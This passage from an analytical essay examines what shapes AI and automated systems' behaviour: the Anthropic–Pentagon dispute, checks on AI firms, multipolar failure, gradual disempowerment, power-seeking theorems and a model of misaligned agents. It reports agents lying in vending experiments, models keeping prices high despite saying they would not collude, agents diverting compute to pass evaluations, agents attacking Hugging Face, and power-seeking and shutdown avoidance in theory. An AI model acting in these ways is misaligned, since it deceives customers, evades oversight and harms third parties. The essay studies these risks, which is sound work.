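Anthropic kept its two prohibitions although Hegseth had warned it of the consequences. In court it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company interested only in next year's revenue would probably have signed, so the refusal is evidence that something besides immediate profit influenced its leaders.

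Anthropic's refusal may still be profitable in the long run. The appeals court observed that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Investors may have valued it for unrelated reasons, such as the quality of its models, but the refusal may also have helped it attract customers and researchers who share its concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests the refusal appealed to the people AI companies compete to hire. A supplier may also fear being blamed if its model kills the wrong person. Anthropic's leaders could have acted from conviction while also expecting some of these benefits, and the court record does not provide enough evidence to separate these motives.

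Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's limits even before the deadline, since the company gave up most of its restrictions while the department could turn to other suppliers. The two restrictions it kept limited what Anthropic would sell, but not what the military could do with a model from a company that accepted "all lawful uses". Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several independent suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but here that has the opposite effect, because a customer with many suppliers can replace the one that refuses.

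The appeals court's ruling gives makers another reason to offer fewer limits. The National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. A smaller company than Anthropic might not survive designation, and its directors would have to weigh that risk before refusing the government anything. In this case the state, which people usually look to to restrain companies, acted as a customer with its own aims.

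### Who pays the checker and who can stop a release

A check on an AI company can fail because the company controls the checker's income or because the checker can only give advice. The checks on OpenAI and Anthropic differ on both points.

| Check | Who pays | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | Any release of a model by OpenAI |
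| California's attorney general | The public; OpenAI's nonprofit repays the cost of outside experts | No release directly; can challenge changes to OpenAI's structure in court |
| A lawsuit by a competitor or donor | The plaintiff | Whatever a judge orders, often years later |
| The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | The public | Sales of a model in the EU |

Reviewers paid by a company do not always have a financial reason to favor it. California's attorney general chooses the experts who review a major change at OpenAI, and the nonprofit must reimburse their reasonable costs whatever they conclude, so they have no financial reason to please OpenAI. Their role is narrow, though. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the business, but OpenAI does not have to notify him before it releases a model.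 He would learn in advance if the Safety and Security Committee were about to lose some of its authority, but not if the committee stopped using it.

The European Commission has broader powers over the models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, fine the maker, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Shareholders and executives have no say in the decision, which removes the conflict that affects OpenAI's committee. But the Commission can act only within the EU's market, and the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission therefore could not have settled whether the Pentagon may use Claude for autonomous weapons.

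## Which explanation fits the cases

There are five competing explanations for an automated control system's behaviour. The cause could be the people the machine replaced, its designers, its owners, competition between owners, or the machine itself. Which explanation is right matters because appointing new directors, rewriting an objective or changing the rules of a market works only if it addresses the cause.

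### Self-interest, design and delegation

The most optimistic explanation is that automation removes self-interest. The Institute for Autonomous Companies and, more cautiously, Armour and Eidenmueller argue that a machine has no career or friendships to put before its task. LaCroix (2026) supports this premise in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. A human agent has her own values, so she may always come into conflict with her employer, whereas an AI system has only the objective people program into it. But LaCroix doesn't share the optimism, because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly.

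The same premise supports a gloomier explanation, in which designers build their own interests into the machine. Noble argued this about numerical control, and Winner about the low bridges on Long Island. If they are right, the machine serves its designers' interests even when the buyer means well.

Other writers start with the owner. In their view, owners' interests pass down a chain of delegation, and part of what the owners want is lost at each step. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide a single delegation into three steps. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. Each step can fail:

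- The owner of a social network asks for engagement, forgetting that he also cares about political polarisation.
- A man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", and it rings his boss instead of his brother Jonathan.
- A developer leaves race out of a hiring program's data, but the program learns to use names and addresses as substitutes.

Suppose each delegation has three steps, and each step preserves 90 per cent of what the principal wanted (an invented figure). One delegation would then preserve about 73 per cent, and a chain of three about 39 per cent. A machine at the end of such a chain may serve its owner badly even if no one along the way acted in bad faith.

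### Competition that no one controls

Some AI researchers think it matters little who the owners are, because competition rewards profitable systems and eliminates the rest. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry them out. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

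Critch's main example is a story about companies that buy software to do their managers' work. Firms that automate quickly outpace the others, trade mostly with one another and eventually need no human staff. They sell people cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. For the commenter tkgilbert, the practical lesson is to look at monopolies, regulation and unions rather than at what particular firms do.

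Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them rights. If machines did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to firms that did not, and the winners could spend their profits on influencing the law.

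Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence gradual disempowerment. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the extreme version, machines outbid people, who then struggle to meet basic needs, for land and energy. This can happen without any machine seizing power, so making each AI system obey its designer would not be enough to prevent it.

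*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Critch's story also leaves out that if each company's software really served its shareholders, the profits would still belong to people, who could spend them on food and clean water. A defender could answer that boards afraid of falling behind would tell their software to act without consulting them, even though every board wished the others would slow down. In that case, the outcome depends on whether companies or governments can agree on limits.

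### Goals of the machine's own

The remaining explanation is that a capable machine might try to gain money and control and to stay switched on, whatever its purpose, because these help with almost any aim. These are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it get something else. A machine could develop them without a greedy owner or a rival. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that very different systems would develop some of the same drives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and turned the whole planet into computing equipment.

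Sceptics including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine has no evolved drive to dominate, and that people who fear one are projecting human instincts onto it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) was written partly to settle this dispute. It measures the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to the best outcome it can reach and stay there. The best of *n* such values is on average *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent that can only remain switched off has a power of 0.5, one that can reach two outcomes has a power of 0.67, and one that can reach nine has a power of 0.9.

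For most goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and run either a café or a bookshop. Its goal gives these three outcomes the values 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Being off is best in two of the six orders, and staying on is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The agent has to look ahead, but it doesn't need an instinct for power. If it cares only about its next step, and each action leads to one next state, neither switching off nor staying on has an advantage.

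This answers the sceptics' objection that fear of power-seeking machines must rest on a human instinct, but it doesn't show that any existing machine seeks power. The theorems describe agents that always choose the best possible plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only to the extent that they optimise their training reward. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the few they choose.

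*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

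Thorstad thinks language models may have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, which is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a badly specified goal. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would act, because in the pricing research by Fish and colleagues, ChatGPT also said it would not collude, but similar models kept prices high.

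*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes such goals without attributing desires to the machine. According to Aristotle, an artefact's purpose comes from outside it. Wood has no tendency to serve as a bed, but a carpenter who decides to make one must give it a stable, roughly level surface. Similarly, if people train a system to plan far ahead and deploy it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources for its task even though nobody asked it to. Such behaviour may also arise by accident, when training data, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw.

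Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than try to eliminate them as if they were software bugs. He suggests, for example, shortening the period over which a system plans, which fits Turner and colleagues' finding that a short-sighted agent has no particular reason to keep its options open. On Fourie's account, a machine's pursuit of money still depends on a purpose that people gave it, so this explanation overlaps with the one about delegation.

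### What would change if people changed one part?

The table applies the counterfactual test to each case. "Shown" means somebody made the change, in an experiment or in practice, and the result is known. "Inferred" means documents, testimony or a comparison make the answer likely. The operator is whoever makes or carries out the decisions. In some experiments, the operator is the AI model.

| Case | Different operator | Different owner | Different objective | Different market |
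|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Firms that tried unskilled operators often gave up (shown) | Operators might edit programs, as at Kongsberg (inferred) | Recorded movements might have served for ordinary parts (inferred) | Numerical control would have spread more slowly without Air Force money (inferred) |
| Wage payments in India | No change in the automated step (inferred) | An owner who gained from theft would drop the system (inferred) | Different people might gain (inferred) | No market |
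| Diella | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Robodebt | Little change (inferred) | More checks if savings mattered less (inferred) | Fewer false debts (inferred) | No market |
| WISeR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; no state in the trial uses a flat fee | Unknown |
| Pricing experiments | Prices depend on the model (shown) | Little change if the new owner also wants profit (inferred) | Lower prices (shown) | Near-competitive prices with five sellers (shown) |
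| RealPage | Unknown | Easier rent cuts if the vendor gained nothing from high rents (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook's feed | Unknown | Wider use of a tested remedy (inferred) | Less false content (shown) | Less fear of losing users (inferred) |
| Chatbot selling books | Unknown | Less promotion if sponsors did not pay (inferred) | Fewer sponsored choices (shown) | Unknown |
| Die-roll reports | Human agents refused to cheat more often (shown) | Honest instructions produced honest reports (shown) | More honesty with written rules than with a profit dial (shown) | No market |
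| Vending agents | More or fewer lies, depending on the model (shown) | Little change if the instruction stays the same (inferred) | Unknown | No cartels without rivals, but still some lies (shown) |
| Grok | Unknown | Politics closer to other chatbots' (inferred) | Different political answers (shown) | Unknown |
| X's feed | Unknown | Unknown | A smaller share of conservative posts (shown) | Unknown |
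| OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI's staff helped reverse the dismissal of its chief executive (shown) | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer concessions to the Pentagon (inferred) |

For machine tools, the contrast between Kongsberg and Lynn favours the delegation explanation over the design explanation, because the two had similar machines but different rules about who could program them. Noble's interviews still support the design explanation for an earlier stage, when companies were choosing which kind of machine to develop.

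The Indian trials fit the first explanation if we look only at the automated step. Automation removed the officials' self-interest from that step but did not determine who would benefit instead, since workers gained in Andhra Pradesh and the central government gained in Bihar.

In the pricing experiments, competition worked against the owners. Five sellers overcharged customers far less than two did, although all of them sought profit. In Critch's story, competition harms people because the companies can leave others to bear the damage they cause, and those others have no way to refuse. Competition can therefore protect customers who can buy elsewhere while doing nothing for, say, people whose water a factory uses up.

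The vending results come closest to testing whether machines form goals of their own. The agents' pursuit of money is poor evidence that they do, because Andon Labs had told them to make money. Their lies are better evidence, because nobody had told them to lie and the lies served that goal. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so lying was not necessary in Fourie's sense, and buyers who chose the top earner would not have selected a liar. It would be clearer evidence of an instrumental goal if an agent told only to keep customers happy hoarded cash or tried to avoid being switched off.

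The competition and ownership explanations also differ on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If competition alone determined what companies sell, Anthropic would have accepted the contract. Its refusal shows that its leaders' choices also affected what it sold, even if competition among suppliers limited the effect on the military.

### Aligned with whom?

Writers disagree partly because they have different people in mind when they ask whether a machine does what it should. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. Their "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which includes the owner. They call a system socially aligned when it pursues society's broader goals and takes account of everyone it affects.

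In both versions of their example, Mark builds a program to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. Only his reaction differs. If he is dismayed, the program isn't doing what he wants, so direct alignment is missing. If he learns of the polarisation and does not change course, the program is doing what he wants, and only social alignment is missing. Facebook's history seems to include some of each, with 2018 closer to the first and 2020 closer to the second.

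A system that serves its owner perfectly can still harm others through externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Suppose a change to a feed earns its owner 10 and costs other people 15. A directly aligned system would make the change, but a socially aligned one would not, because the total is −5. If the change cost others only 6, society might accept it, because social alignment requires weighing harm to others against the benefits, not eliminating it.

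It is harder to say what society wants. Suppose three residents rank three plans for a town's speed cameras.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Schools | Hill | None |
| Ben | Hill | None | Schools |
| Cleo | None | Schools | Hill |

The town prefers schools to the hill, the hill to no cameras, and no cameras to schools, each by two votes to one. These preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining preferences, short of letting one person decide, can avoid every difficulty of this kind. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that systems follow society's preferences only where there is broad agreement, for example that saving lives is good. Where people disagree, political institutions must settle the matter.

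LaCroix goes further and argues that alignment is always relative to particular people and always a matter of degree, so it makes no sense to call a complex system simply "aligned". He distinguishes shareholders, who in his usage include developers, users and regulators as well as investors, from stakeholders, the people the system affects. The worst failures occur when the two groups are different people. He lists two other sources of trouble, a poor objective and a lack of information about what the system is doing. Predictive policing combines all three. A program that learns from arrest records sends police to places they already patrol heavily, which produces more arrests there, and the residents have little power to correct it.

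LaCroix expects the problem to grow as companies sell general-purpose systems to more kinds of people. The problem is easier to handle in narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because the task is precise and few people have conflicting interests in the answer.

The two accounts differ less over Robodebt than over the Pentagon case. Almost everyone agrees that people should not have to pay debts they do not owe, so Korinek and Balwit's standard is enough to condemn the scheme. Americans have no comparable agreement on whether a supplier may refuse to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons. It is therefore more useful to ask, as LaCroix does, who counts as a principal and who can contest the decision than to ask whether Claude was aligned with society.

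### Can markets discipline a misaligned agent?

Owners lose money when an agent wastes their resources, so market forces might restrain it without any regulation. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, builds a mathematical model of this possibility. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses an amount *a* for the firm's work and diverts the rest, *b*, to something that only looks like success, such as passing an evaluation without doing the job. It chooses *b* to maximise

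*m* × profit(*a*) + ψ · log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here ψ is the weight the agent gives to apparent success, *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal, and *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. That share is below 1 because diversion throughout the economy raises the risk of a disaster that destroys output at every firm.

Market prices limit how much computing capacity the agent diverts from useful work. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms get less use from their workers and want to hire fewer, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, and because the agent's objective includes profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would. With a small enough ψ, it diverts nothing, even though its objective is still misaligned.

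The risk of disaster has the opposite effect. A disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's score, so useful work becomes less attractive than the score when a disaster seems likely. Agents then divert more, which makes a disaster even more likely. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, where a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, the same economy can settle at either of two stable points.

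| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | About 14% | About 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 67% |
| Expected human consumption, compared with no diversion | 86% | 2% |

The diversion figures come directly from the paper, and the other rows follow from its formulas. Agents' expectations of one another determine which point the economy reaches.

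These results depend on strong assumptions: firms are small and identical, the supply of labour is fixed, no firm can produce anything without AI, and owners know their agents' objectives but can't enforce how the agents use the capacity. Pinter later relaxes some of these assumptions. When owners pay to check their agents, for example, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit.

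Pinter asked leading AI models to estimate realistic values. Their central estimates imply little diversion and a single stable outcome, but he calls the exercise exploratory, and the models were assessing the behaviour of systems like themselves.

An agent's unauthorised actions can also harm other firms. Pinter gives the example of July 2026, when another firm's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face neither owned the agents nor paid for their work, so it could not have restrained them by paying less.

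Pinter's model keeps the agents' objectives fixed, so it does not test whether competition gradually selects harmful systems, as Critch and Kulveit et al. fear. It also assumes that the owner's profit is the proper purpose of the work. In WISeR, a company may profit when a doctor gives up after a wrongful refusal. An agent that produced more of these refusals would not be diverting anything in Pinter's sense, and his price mechanism would give it no reason to stop.
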